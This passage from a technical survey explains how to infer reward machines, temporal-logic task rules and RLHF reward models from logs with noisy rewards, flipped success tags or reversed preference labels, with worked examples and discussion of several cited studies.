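The observer's log of someone else's behaviour contains the agent's state at every step. If the propositions depend only on the state, the observer can estimate the map from states to propositions using all the detector's readings together, then relabel every old prefix without discarding any episodes. If the map is fixed, an observer who knew the agent's policy exactly could also ignore the detector and use the 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues, which works from raw states.

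## When rewards or success labels are misrecorded

A log can record every proposition correctly but the outcome incorrectly. A meter may record each reward with a small error, or an operator may label a successful run as a failure. An exact learner fails with either kind of error, but the two need different remedies.

### Why small reward errors add nodes

Take the robot that earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office. Its machine needs two nodes, one for before the coffee and one for after. Suppose that the meter reads 0 correctly but is off by up to 0.1 whenever it records a delivery:

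| Propositions | Recorded reward at the last step |
|---|---|
| office | 0 |
| coffee, office | 0.97 |
| coffee, none, office | 1.04 |
| coffee, none, none, office | 0.99 |

The proposition "office" has four different rewards here, so an exact learner needs four nodes. Each delivery that takes a new number of steps will almost certainly produce a new reward, which requires another node. If the robot then repeats the second run and the meter reads 0.98, no machine of any size can fit both rewards.

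### Stochastic reward machines

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) describe machines in which each combination of node and proposition gives a probability distribution over rewards within a bounded interval, instead of a single number. The transitions between nodes remain deterministic. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval has zero width.

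The paper's example is a miner who must find equipment, dig up platinum or gold, and take it to a market without stepping into a trap. Prices and purity vary, so platinum brings between 0.8 and 1.2 and gold between 0.9 and 1.3, with every value in the range equally likely. One sentence in the paper swaps the two ores. The variation is part of the task, but the same mathematics applies to a meter with a known error tolerance.

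The learner only has to recover the expected rewards, not the whole distribution. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with the same expected reward at every step of every sequence have the same optimal policy.

The learner must know a bound ε on the noise, which is half the width of the widest interval. A machine is consistent with a recorded run if every reward in it lies within ε of the machine's expected reward at that step. The search extends the exact encoding of Xu and colleagues by adding a real number o for the expected reward at each node and proposition. If the log shows reward r when proposition ℓ follows prefix λ, the constraint for each node u is

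$$x_{\lambda,u} \;\Rightarrow\; |o_{u,\ell} - r| \le \varepsilon$$

where x is true if λ leads to u. The solver therefore has to handle arithmetic as well as logic. As before, it returns the smallest machine that fits.

With ε = 0.1, the three deliveries in the coffee log require an expected reward between 0.94 and 1.07. A single value can satisfy all three, so they can share a node, and the later reading of 0.98 fits too. The trip without coffee still needs a separate node, which gives the correct total of two.

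### How the learner revises its machine

The learner acts on its current machine until it records a run inconsistent with that machine. It first tries to repair the machine by shifting the expected rewards without changing the transitions. If no shift works, it calls the solver for new transitions.

After either change, it resets each expected reward to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards recorded there, because the average could break consistency. With readings of 0.90, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.10, for example, the average is 1.05, which is 0.15 from the lowest reading, while the midpoint, 1.00, is within 0.1 of all four. The midpoint is a biased estimate if the noise is lopsided, so in that case Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in an extended version of the paper, keep two copies of the machine. One uses midpoints to detect inconsistent runs, and the other uses averages to train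 the agent.

The method converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards, and so to an optimal policy, if the agent keeps exploring, episodes are long enough, and the noise never completely hides a difference in average reward. The last condition means that two reward distributions must have the same average if a single interval of width 2ε can cover both.

The proof first shows that the learner never returns to a set of transitions it has abandoned. The true transitions always fit, so the search never needs more nodes than they have. Only finitely many sets of transitions exist up to that size, so the learner must eventually settle on one. If that final machine gave the same output to two distributions with different averages, their combined range would be wider than 2ε. The log would eventually contain two rewards too far apart for any shift to fit both, and the learner would have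 to abandon the machine. Once the learner has settled, the midpoints converge to the true averages.

The miner's task narrowly satisfies the condition. With ε at 0.2, the prices of the two ores together span 0.8 to 1.3, a width of 0.5, which exceeds the permitted 0.4. Until the log contains a platinum price and a gold price more than 0.4 apart, the smallest consistent machine treats the ores as the same. The chance of such a gap is about 3 per cent after one delivery of each ore and about 76 per cent after ten of each.

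### What the wrong noise bound does

If the bound is too small, the learner has the same problem as with exact fitting. At ε = 0.1, the rewards in a quarter of all pairs of platinum deliveries would differ by more than the machine allows, and no machine would fit such a pair if both deliveries came from the same sequence of propositions.

If the bound is too large, the learner misses real distinctions. At ε = 0.25, it would never separate gold from platinum. At 0.65, a single node that gives a reward of 0.65 for reaching the market would fit every run, including runs where the miner arrived with nothing. The agent would then walk straight to the market and receive a reward of 0.

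No error bound ε works if the logger occasionally drops a reward. If the coffee log shows 0 for one delivery and 1.04 for another, ε must be at least 0.52 to cover both. That bound also lets a trip without coffee share a node with a delivery, so the inferred reward function no longer separates the two. Because all the constraints are hard, the method tolerates a small error in every reward but not a large error in one. An observer who expects dropped rewards could make each reward constraint soft, which Corazza and colleagues do not try.

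### The two case studies

Corazza and colleagues compared their method with the exact learner of Xu and colleagues and with a baseline that replays each inconsistent run several times, averages the rewards, and passes the averages to the exact learner. They ran each method ten times.

In the mining task, which was run for three million steps, the new method reached an average reward of 1 sooner than the baseline, which replayed each run 20 times. Corazza and colleagues describe this reward as optimal. The exact learner ran out of time while inferring larger and larger machines. Since platinum brings an average reward of 1, the reward curves may not show whether the method had learned to tell the ores apart.

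The second task is a farming cycle in which the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell, in that order. One kind of sale earns a reward of 1.6 to 2.4, and breaking the order incurs a penalty of 0.8 to 1.2. The field changes at random between good, medium and bad, and its condition at harvest affects the price. The new method learned the optimal policy within 25,000 steps, while the exact learner again timed out.

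The baseline got stuck even though it needed only five samples of each run. The propositions in this task record every change in the field, and the most likely change at each step has a probability of 0.8. A particular run of 20 steps therefore has at most about a 1 per cent chance of recurring, even if the agent repeats all its actions. This is also a serious weakness of averaging for observers, who usually can't ask for a replay.

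When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks. The extended version of the paper adds a comparison with two neural-network methods. One received the last 200 labels as input, and the other received the structure of the true machine. Both earned much less reward than the new method.

### Runs tagged as success or failure

Often the log has no reward values, only a label marking each run as a success or failure. An observer can still infer the task from these labels if they can find a rule that the successful runs satisfy and the failed ones don't.

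Temporal logic over finite traces is a language for such rules, which combines propositions with "not", "and", "or" and operators that refer to later steps of a finite run. F a ("eventually a") means that a holds now or at some later step, G a ("always a") that it holds at every step from now on, X a ("next a") that it holds at the next step, and a U b ("a until b") that b holds at some step and a at every step before it. The rule "reach the goal without first touching water or a wall" is then

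$$(\neg \text{water} \wedge \neg \text{wall}) \;\mathbf{U}\; \text{goal}$$

The size of a formula is the number of different subformulas it contains, including itself. For example, F a has size 2 because its subformulas are a and F a.

If no run is labelled both a success and a failure, some formula matches every label, because it can list how each success differs from each failure. Such a formula is too large to be useful as a description. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, therefore look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a share κ of the runs, where the observer sets κ in advance.

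The search is a weighted MAX-SAT problem with two groups of hard constraints:

- The first group makes the solution a well-formed formula. Each of n numbered positions holds one operator or proposition, and an operator can apply only to positions with lower numbers.
- The second group gives the formula its meaning. For each run, position and step, a variable records whether that subformula holds there. If position 5 is "next" applied to position 3, for example, then position 5 holds at a step exactly when position 3 holds at the following one.

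Each tag sets a soft constraint that the whole formula should hold at the first step of a run tagged as a success and fail at the first step of a run tagged as a failure. The weights add up to 1, so if they are equal, the total weight of the broken constraints is the share of misclassified runs. The solver starts with formulas of size 1 and stops at the first size whose best formula keeps this total within the set limit.

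Shehab and colleagues limit the size and minimise the errors. Here the observer limits the errors and the solver minimises the size.

### Ten runs, one wrong tag

Suppose that a robot succeeds whenever it visits room a. The log has ten runs, in which a dot stands for a step outside the room:

| Tag | Runs |
|---|---|
| Success | `a...`, `..a...`, `...a...`, `..aa.`, `....a..` |
| Failure | `..`, `...`, `....`, `.....`, `.a...` |

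The last failure has the wrong tag. To fit all ten tags, a formula must reject `.a...` but accept `..a...`, which differs only in having one more step before the visit. Without X, no formula can distinguish two runs that differ only in how often a step is repeated. The exact learner therefore has to refer to the time of the visit, for example with

$$\mathbf{F}a \wedge \neg\mathbf{X}a$$

which means "eventually a, but not at the second step". It has size 5, and nothing smaller fits all the tags. With one error allowed, "eventually a" is enough:

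| Budget κ | Errors allowed | Smallest formula | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | "eventually a, but not at the second step", or another of size 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 to just below 0.4 | 1 to 3 | "eventually a" | 2 |
| 0.4 or more | 4 or more | "a at the first step" | 1 |

"Eventually a" misclassifies only the run with the wrong tag. An observer can check by hand just the tags of the misclassified runs.

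### Choosing the budget

Gaglione and colleagues show that if the true formula disagrees with at most a fraction κ of the labels, the solver never returns a formula larger than the true one. A learner that must fit every label has no such guarantee once a label is wrong. The guarantee covers only size, so the solver may return a smaller formula that is wrong.

The budget κ has to cover the errors in the actual sample, where the error rate can exceed the average. If each of 100 tags is independently wrong with probability 5 per cent, more than five will be wrong in about 38 per cent of samples, and κ = 0.05 will then be too small. A budget of 0.09 would be enough in about 97 per cent of samples.

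An observer with no estimate of the error rate can get some guidance from the best loss at each size. In the example, the loss falls from 0.4 at size 1 to 0.1 at size 2, but removing the last error takes three more subformulas. A sharp drop followed by slow progress suggests that the remaining errors have no simple pattern. They may be wrong tags, but a real, rare condition would look the same.

A generous budget is therefore risky. Suppose every tag is correct and 4 per cent of the runs reach the goal after touching water or a wall, and so count as failures. With κ = 0.05, the solver can replace the full rule with "eventually goal", which omits the prohibition. As with reward machines, the observer is most likely to lose a prohibition that the agent seldom violates.

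Systematic errors don't fit into a small budget either. Suppose a logger stops early and labels every slow delivery a failure, and slow deliveries make up 20 per cent of the runs. At κ = 0.1, "eventually office" then disagrees with more labels than the budget allows, so the solver will probably add a deadline that the task does not have.

### Splitting the search into a tree

The search becomes slow as formulas grow, so Gaglione and colleagues also build decision trees. The solver finds a small formula that separates successes from failures moderately well, with a score of at least μ. The algorithm splits the runs by whether they satisfy it, then repeats the process on each part. A branch ends when the less common label makes up at most a share κ of its runs.

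This search gives successes and failures half the total weight each. Otherwise, in a sample with one success and 99 failures, it would favour the formula "false", which is right 99 per cent of the time but sends every run down the same branch, so the process would never end.

Gaglione and colleagues tested both methods on 148 samples generated from 12 common formulas. Each sample had between 12 and 1,000 runs of up to 15 steps. They then made a noisy copy of each sample by reversing up to 5 per cent of the tags at random, and gave every method 900 seconds per sample:

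| Method | Timeouts, clean | Mean time, clean | Mean size, clean | Timeouts, noisy | Mean time, noisy | Mean size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT | 36 | 293 s | 3.76 | 124 | 781 s | 5.96 |
| MAX-SAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 357 s | 3.47 | 130 | 801 s | 4.89 |
| MAX-SAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 218 s | 2.86 | 87 | 549 s | 2.95 |
| MAX-SAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 212 s | 2.59 | 40 | 276 s | 2.54 |
| Tree, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.8 | 23 | 175 s | 6.77 | 85 | 544 s | 7.05 |
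| Tree, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.6 | 7 | 75 s | 30.91 | 38 | 282 s | 56.55 |

Noise of at most 5 per cent made exact SAT fail on 124 of the 148 samples, up from 36 without noise. MAX-SAT does not help if its error budget is too small to cover the noise; at κ = 0.001 it did slightly worse than exact SAT. MAX-SAT saves time by stopping at a smaller formula, so it is no faster when both methods need a formula of the same size.

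The results for κ = 0.1 look best partly because the problem is easier at that setting. On the clean samples, the mean formula size fell from 3.76 with exact SAT to 2.59 with κ = 0.1, even though there were no wrong tags to ignore. A formula smaller than the smallest exact one must misclassify at least one correctly tagged example, so some of the improvement came from leaving out real parts of the task. At least eight of the 12 original formulas have five or more subformulas. Gaglione and colleagues report times and sizes but not how often each method recovered the original formula, which is what an observer most needs to know.

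The trees save time but are harder to read. At μ = 0.6, only seven clean samples timed out, but a formula with 31 subformulas is hard to interpret, and the formulas for noisy samples averaged almost 57.

A second test used a version of the logic with numerical thresholds and time windows. The runs came from a simulated robot that pushes a ball, and the aim was to describe how each of its four strategies differed from the other three. For one strategy, the solver took 37 seconds to find a formula of size 2 that misclassified 19.3 per cent of the runs. A formula of size 3 reduced this to 15.7 per cent but took 38 minutes to find. Every budget κ from 19.3 to just under 33.3 per cent gives the same size-2 formula, so the exact choice of κ often doesn't matter.

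### Learning to predict what comes next

Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid the need for consistency by choosing nodes that help predict the agent's next observation. In the cookie task from the first section, "ate a cookie" is a proposition, so a machine with one node reproduces every reward. That machine is useless as memory because it doesn't record where the cookie might be. The machine they want has four nodes, which represent no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, and a cookie in each of the two rooms where one can appear.

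For each node u and current set of propositions l, let N(u,l) be the collection of different observations that have ever come next in the log. The learner minimises

$$\sum_t \ln |N(u_t, l_t)|$$

over machines with at most a chosen number of nodes, which was ten in the experiments. If only one thing ever follows, the step adds nothing to the sum, and if two things have followed, it adds ln 2. Every machine has a finite score, so no log can leave the learner without an answer.

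The learner chooses the nodes without using the recorded rewards, then sets each reward to the average recorded for that node and those propositions. If a logger drops one delivery reward in fifty at random, the learned reward is about 0.98 instead of 1, and the transitions don't change. The method can handle the error that a stochastic reward machine can't, as long as the nodes that predict observations also separate the histories with different rewards.

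The method is much more sensitive to misread propositions. Suppose the same observation follows a certain node on all 1,000 visits, but the detector misreads it once. The collection then has two members, and each of the 1,000 visits adds ln 2, for a total of 693. A score based on how often each observation occurs would add only about 8. This penalty strongly favours using extra nodes to isolate one misreading. Toro Icarte and colleagues list noisy detectors among the problems they have not solved.

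The score ignores frequencies, so it can also miss a real effect. In one of the paper's examples, a force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button switches the force off. Pressing the button changes how likely each move is to succeed but not which observations are possible, so a machine that tracks whether the button has been pressed scores no better than one that doesn't.

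The solver is a local search that changes one transition at a time and avoids machines it has already tried. On a million recorded steps, it took under two and a half minutes with 62 parallel workers. Agents that used the learned machines came close to the best possible reward in two of three test environments, while four neural-network methods made little progress in any of them.

The four-node cookie machine contains more detail than an observer needs to know what the agent is rewarded for. Three of its nodes record facts about the environment and all have the same reward. The observer would still have to work out which distinctions affect the reward and merge the nodes that differ only in other ways.

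## Reward models fitted to comparisons that are sometimes reversed

The methods so far produce machines and formulas that a person can read. Developers of language models usually use a reward model instead, which is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. They fit the network to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model then learns to act on any wrong judgements that the network learned from.

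### The Bradley–Terry model

In a common set-up, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to rewards. If Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the rater picks the first with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only gaps matter, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the usual training rule, which is to minimise the average of

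$$\ell(\Delta) = -\ln \sigma(\Delta)$$

where Δ is now the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one.

The Bradley–Terry model can handle contradictory labels. In the first section, when two raters disagreed about the same pair of patrols, no reward function fitted both labels. Under this model, an even split means a reward gap of zero. If 88 raters in 100 choose the first answer, the gap is about 2, and the other 12 labels count as ordinary variation.

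Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning make a similar assumption about demonstrators. They use the choice rule from the first section, usually with a number β that measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. The probability of an action with value Q is then proportional to exp(βQ). With two actions and β = 1, this is Bradley–Terry with values in place of rewards. The demonstrator then picks an action that is worse by 2 about 12 per cent of the time, but one that is worse by 10 only about once in 22,000 choices. Slips do not follow this rule, because a tired rater can click on the wrong answer however bad it is.

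### What uniform flips do to the rewards

Suppose that a fixed share ε of clicks land on the wrong answer, whatever the answers are. The log then shows the first answer winning with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With a true gap of 2 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119, or about 0.728. A developer who ignores the flips fits the gap that gives 0.728 under Bradley–Terry, which is ln(0.728/0.272), or about 0.99. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

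| True gap | Share of wins in the log | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| 6 | 79.9% | 1.38 |

When each label has a 20 per cent chance of being reversed, small gaps in fitted reward shrink to about 60 per cent of their true size, and larger gaps shrink proportionally more. Even if every rater means to choose the first answer, it wins only 80 per cent of the time, so the fitted gap for a pair cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. This is also the log-odds weight that a MAX-SAT solver would give to such a label.

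The fitted model keeps the true order of any two answers that raters compare directly often enough, but it may not keep the order of two answers that are connected only through comparisons with other answers. Suppose four answers w, x, y and z have true rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Raters compare w with z, x with y, and y with z, and the fitted gaps are 1.32, 0.57 and 0.99. With z set at 0, w gets 1.32 and x gets 0.57 + 0.99 = 1.56, so x ranks above w although its true reward is lower. This happens because the single large gap shrinks by more than the two smaller ones combined.

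These figures assume many ratings of each pair. With only one label per pair, a large network may fit every label, including the reversed ones. If the fitted rewards rank every pair as its label does, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss, so no finite scale minimises it. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their version of the model, which uses graded comparisons, and add a penalty to keep the scale finite.

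### Flips that depend on the answers

If the chance that a label is flipped depends on what the answers contain, the fitted model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when raters compared them directly. Suppose a short answer has a reward of 1 and a long one has a reward of 0, so raters would choose the short one 73.1 per cent of the time. If carelessness makes them switch from the short answer to the long one with probability 0.4, and never the other way, the short answer wins 0.731 × 0.6 = 43.9 per cent of comparisons. The fitted reward of the short answer minus that of the long one is then −0.25 instead of 1.

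Only 29 per cent of the labels have changed. Flipping the same share of labels uniformly would have left the short answer ahead by 0.39. As with other systematic errors, collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested reward models for a bias towards longer, better formatted answers. They used the hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on 40,000 comparisons picked the better answer only 33.6 per cent of the time, well below chance. The correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.488. This does not prove that the raters made mistakes, since longer answers may have been better in the training data. In that case the model learned a rule that was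 useful there but failed on the benchmark.

### Errors, indifference and disagreement

A win rate of 72.8 per cent has several possible explanations. The reward gap between the two answers may be 2 with a fifth of labels reversed, or 0.99 with none reversed. Or 72.8 per cent of raters may firmly prefer one answer and the rest firmly prefer the other. More labels for this pair would not distinguish these cases.

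Further comparisons help only with extra assumptions. If three answers have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and a fifth of labels are reversed, the fitted gaps are 0.99 for each neighbouring pair and 1.32 for the outer pair. The first two gaps should add up to the third, but they do so only after correcting for a flip rate of 20 per cent. This estimate of the flip rate depends on the assumption that choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly. A mixed population of raters could produce the same pattern without any labelling errors.

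Asking the same rater twice can reveal firm disagreement, because a rater with a settled opinion will repeat it. If each choice is an independent draw, the two choices agree only about 60 per cent of the time, but either slips or wavering can produce this figure. A developer can also estimate the flip rate by including comparisons with an obvious answer. If raters get 40 of 200 wrong, the rate on those comparisons is about 20 per cent, give or take 3 points, but it may be higher on difficult ones.

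Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in *CleanRM* that flip rates for individual examples generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone. They illustrate the problem with two suitable replies to a user, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help and treat a rater who prefers reassurance as a source of noise. That is a choice about whose preferences the model should represent. If the two kinds of rater want different things, correcting one group's labels replaces its preferences with the other's.

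### A loss that corrects for flips

If the flip rate is known, the developer can change the loss so that it has the right value on average. We need a new loss ℓ̃ whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. This must hold whichever answer the rater meant to choose:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta)$$

$$\varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(\Delta) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(-\Delta)$$

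Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms in ℓ̃(−Δ) cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, we get

$$\tilde\ell(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Natarajan and colleagues published a more general form of this correction for ordinary classifiers in 2013, with a separate flip rate for each label. Pan and colleagues derive the same form for reward models. It reduces to the formula above when the two rates are equal.

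For Bradley–Terry, ℓ(−Δ) equals ℓ(Δ) + Δ, so the corrected loss is just

$$\tilde\ell(\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

At ε = 0.2 the correction subtracts Δ/3. With a gap of 2, the ordinary loss for a correct label is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.540 if the recorded label is correct and 2.794 if it is reversed. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, which equals the ordinary loss for a correct label. Minimising the average corrected loss over many ratings therefore recovers the true gap of 2, whereas minimising the ordinary loss gives 0.99.

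The corrected loss is accurate on average but varies more. The difference between the two possible losses is Δ without the correction and Δ/(1 − 2ε) with it, so the variance is 2.8 times as large at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as large at ε = 0.4. Estimating a gap of 2 to the same precision takes about 5.2 times as many labels as without flips.

The corrected loss for a single example also has no lower limit. As Δ grows, ℓ(Δ) approaches zero but −Δ/3 keeps falling, so a network can always lower the loss by widening the gap. The gradient of the ordinary loss fades once the network fits an example well, but the gradient of the corrected loss approaches a nonzero constant. If five raters judge a pair with a true gap of 2, all five recorded choices agree about 21 per cent of the time. When they do, the corrected loss for that pair alone has no minimum.

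The result is also sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the log shows 72.8 per cent and the true ε is 0.2, different assumptions give these gaps:

| Assumed ε | Corrected gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 |
| 0.3 | no finite gap |

Overestimating the error rate ε is more dangerous than underestimating it. If ε is set to 0.3, the comparisons in the log agree more often than that error rate allows, and the fitted reward gap grows without limit.

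An alternative called forward correction includes the flips in the model and uses the loss −ln[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]. It also recovers the true gap from enough ratings if ε is right. At ε = 0.2, the loss for a single label lies between 0.22 and 1.61, so one label cannot dominate. However, a label that strongly contradicts the network's prediction has almost no effect on training, which is useful if the label is wrong but may leave the network's own errors uncorrected.

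### Estimating a flip rate for each answer

CleanRM learns from good-or-bad labels on single answers, such as clicks and likes, which products can collect more easily than comparisons. One network estimates separate flip rates for each answer, namely the chance that a good answer is labelled bad and the chance that a bad answer is labelled good. The corrected loss uses these rates to train a second network, the reward model.

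Pan and colleagues train the first network using a small set of answers with trusted labels. They convert each noisy label, written as 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected value. If 30 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones receive the wrong label, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.17, so that the corrected values average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Training adjusts the network's estimates of these error rates so that the corrected values resemble the trusted labels on similar answers. They measure this resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total difference possible when matching one collection of points to another.

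The proof that the estimated rates converge to the true ones is weaker than it looks, because it concerns averages of the corrected values, while the algorithm matches individual values to trusted labels. A corrected value of 1.5 can never equal a trusted label of 1, and individual labels could match exactly only if the estimated flip rates were zero. The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased is sound, but it assumes that the rates are already right.

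For the experiments, the researchers turned scores from three public datasets into good-or-bad labels. They kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest artificially, at rates that depended on another reward model's score for each answer. The results below are R² values on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

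| Dataset | Uncorrected | One flip rate for all answers | Best competing method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

The uniform correction helped on every dataset, but individual rates helped much more, as we would expect if the flips depend on content. Forward correction with individual rates reached 0.232 on HelpSteer, also below CleanRM. But CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets. On HelpSteer its error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for a method that used no clean labels.

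The artificial flips also suited the method because they depended on a score that another network computed from the same texts. Real errors may depend on things the text does not show, such as how tired the rater was.

### Leaving suspicious labels out

SelectiveRM, an earlier method from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), leaves out suspicious labels instead of correcting them. It matches each recorded label to the network's predictions for similar answers, with a higher penalty if the texts differ or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method may leave a set share of the labels unmatched, and it drops the ones with the highest penalties. Suppose nine of ten nearly identical answers are labelled "good" and one is labelled "bad". Once the network predicts "good" for all ten, every possible match for the "bad" label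 has a high penalty, so training ignores that label.

When 20 per cent of labels were artificially flipped, the method raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each part of the method alone gave much of the gain. Leaving some labels unmatched without comparing the texts gave 0.279 and 0.751 respectively, while comparing the texts but matching every label gave 0.259 and 0.710. The share of labels that may stay unmatched resembles the error budget for temporal formulas in the previous section. Results were best when this share was close to the true share of wrong labels.

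Pan and colleagues' method can discard correct labels for rare cases. If most raters wrongly prefer long answers, the few correct labels disagree with their neighbours, so the method may discard them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when noise looks like a real pattern. Their theoretical guarantee limits the error only on the labels the method keeps, so it does not rule out large errors on the cases it leaves out.

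### Sparse factors and graded comparisons

Duan and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but restrict how the network computes its rewards. Each answer gets a list of non-negative factors, and each factor has a non-negative weight that is the same for all answers. The reward is the weighted sum of the factors. Training penalises departures from a prior that favours values near zero, so most factors and weights should be small. The method represents both as probability distributions to allow for uncertainty.

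The researchers trained on 40,000 comparisons after deliberately corrupting 10 to 40 per cent of the labels. At 40 per cent, their model did up to 16.7 per cent better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and roughly matched an ordinary model trained with 10 to 20 per cent noise. It also raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8 to 74.2 per cent without added noise, so its advantage may come from better generalisation rather than a specific ability to detect wrong labels. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. This result is more relevant than the added-noise tests to errors that depend on content.

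Afsharrad and colleagues use comparisons with seven grades, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". Their model learns thresholds that divide reward gaps into seven ranges. This partly addresses the problem of indifference, because raters can record it directly. A strong preference in the wrong direction is also better evidence of an error than a slight one.

They tested two kinds of artificial corruption. When they moved labels by one grade, the average score on the RewardBench benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label moved. Clean labels gave 0.843. But moving "slightly better" by one grade can at worst make it "about equal", so this is barely a test of reversed preferences.

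In the other test, they replaced labels at random. With 25 per cent of labels replaced, the model performed as well as it did with clean labels, and with 50 per cent replaced it still learned something useful. If the replacements are uniform over the seven grades, three in seven reverse the original preference, so replacing 25 per cent of labels reverses only about 11 per cent of preferences, and replacing 50 per cent reverses about 21 per cent.

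Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranks a pair wrongly, the average reward gap is 0.501, against 3.827 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. They interpret the smaller gap as much lower confidence in wrong answers. However, their penalty on the thresholds probably shrinks the whole reward scale, so the two gaps may not be in comparable units. The number of errors does not depend on the reward scale, and it fell from 433 to 282.

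### How many real labels are wrong

All four studies measured tolerance to noise with artificial corruption. Pan and colleagues also estimated the share of wrong labels in real datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier finds implausible:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
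| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures measure disagreement between labels and software, not human error. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. If the program judged each answer separately, it may have flagged a decent answer because it lost to a better one. If 47.77 per cent of SHP's labels really were uniform flips, no fitted reward gap between two answers in SHP could exceed about 0.09. Low figures are not conclusive either, because a classifier trained on consistently biased labels will rate them as plausible. In UltraFeedback, even the supposedly clean labels come from GPT-4.

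Duan and colleagues provide a small direct measure of human disagreement. Two experts with doctoral backgrounds compared 50 pairs of answers from a language model before and after training with the new reward model. One expert judged 6 per cent of the pairs to be ties and the newer model worse in 42 per cent. The other judged 30 per cent to be ties and the newer model worse in 20 per cent. If both saw the same 50 pairs, they disagreed on at least 12 of them, or 24 per cent. Much of the difference concerns when to call a tie, and the figures do not show that either expert made a mistake.

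### What replaces a limit on size

The observer can prevent a reward machine from fitting every wrong label by limiting its number of nodes. A reward model may have billions of parameters, and developers seldom look for the smallest network that fits, but they restrict the network in other ways. For SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues froze the large language model and trained only a small network on top of it. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds, and Duan and colleagues favour factors near zero.

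Label smoothing is another common restriction. It uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ), which adds the loss for the opposite label where the corrected loss subtracts it. This stops gaps from growing without limit but shrinks them further. At ε = 0.2, the fitted gap in the first example falls from 0.99 to 0.56. When Duan and colleagues trained models on the smaller training set without added noise, label smoothing gave 68.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.8 per cent.

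Developers can also stop training early. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions, so stopping at the right moment can keep them from learning random errors. But systematic errors are also general patterns, so networks may learn them just as early. A validation set with the same bias will not reveal the problem. Preferring the smallest machine fails in a similar way when a few extra nodes can describe the errors.

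These restrictions are also harder to check than a node count. A MAX-SAT solver can prove that its machine is optimal for a given size and list any ties, and the observer can see which labels each machine contradicts. A developer can also list the comparisons that a reward model gets wrong, and SelectiveRM lists the labels it leaves out. But training a large network doesn't prove that it found the best fit, and nobody can list all the other networks that would fit equally well.

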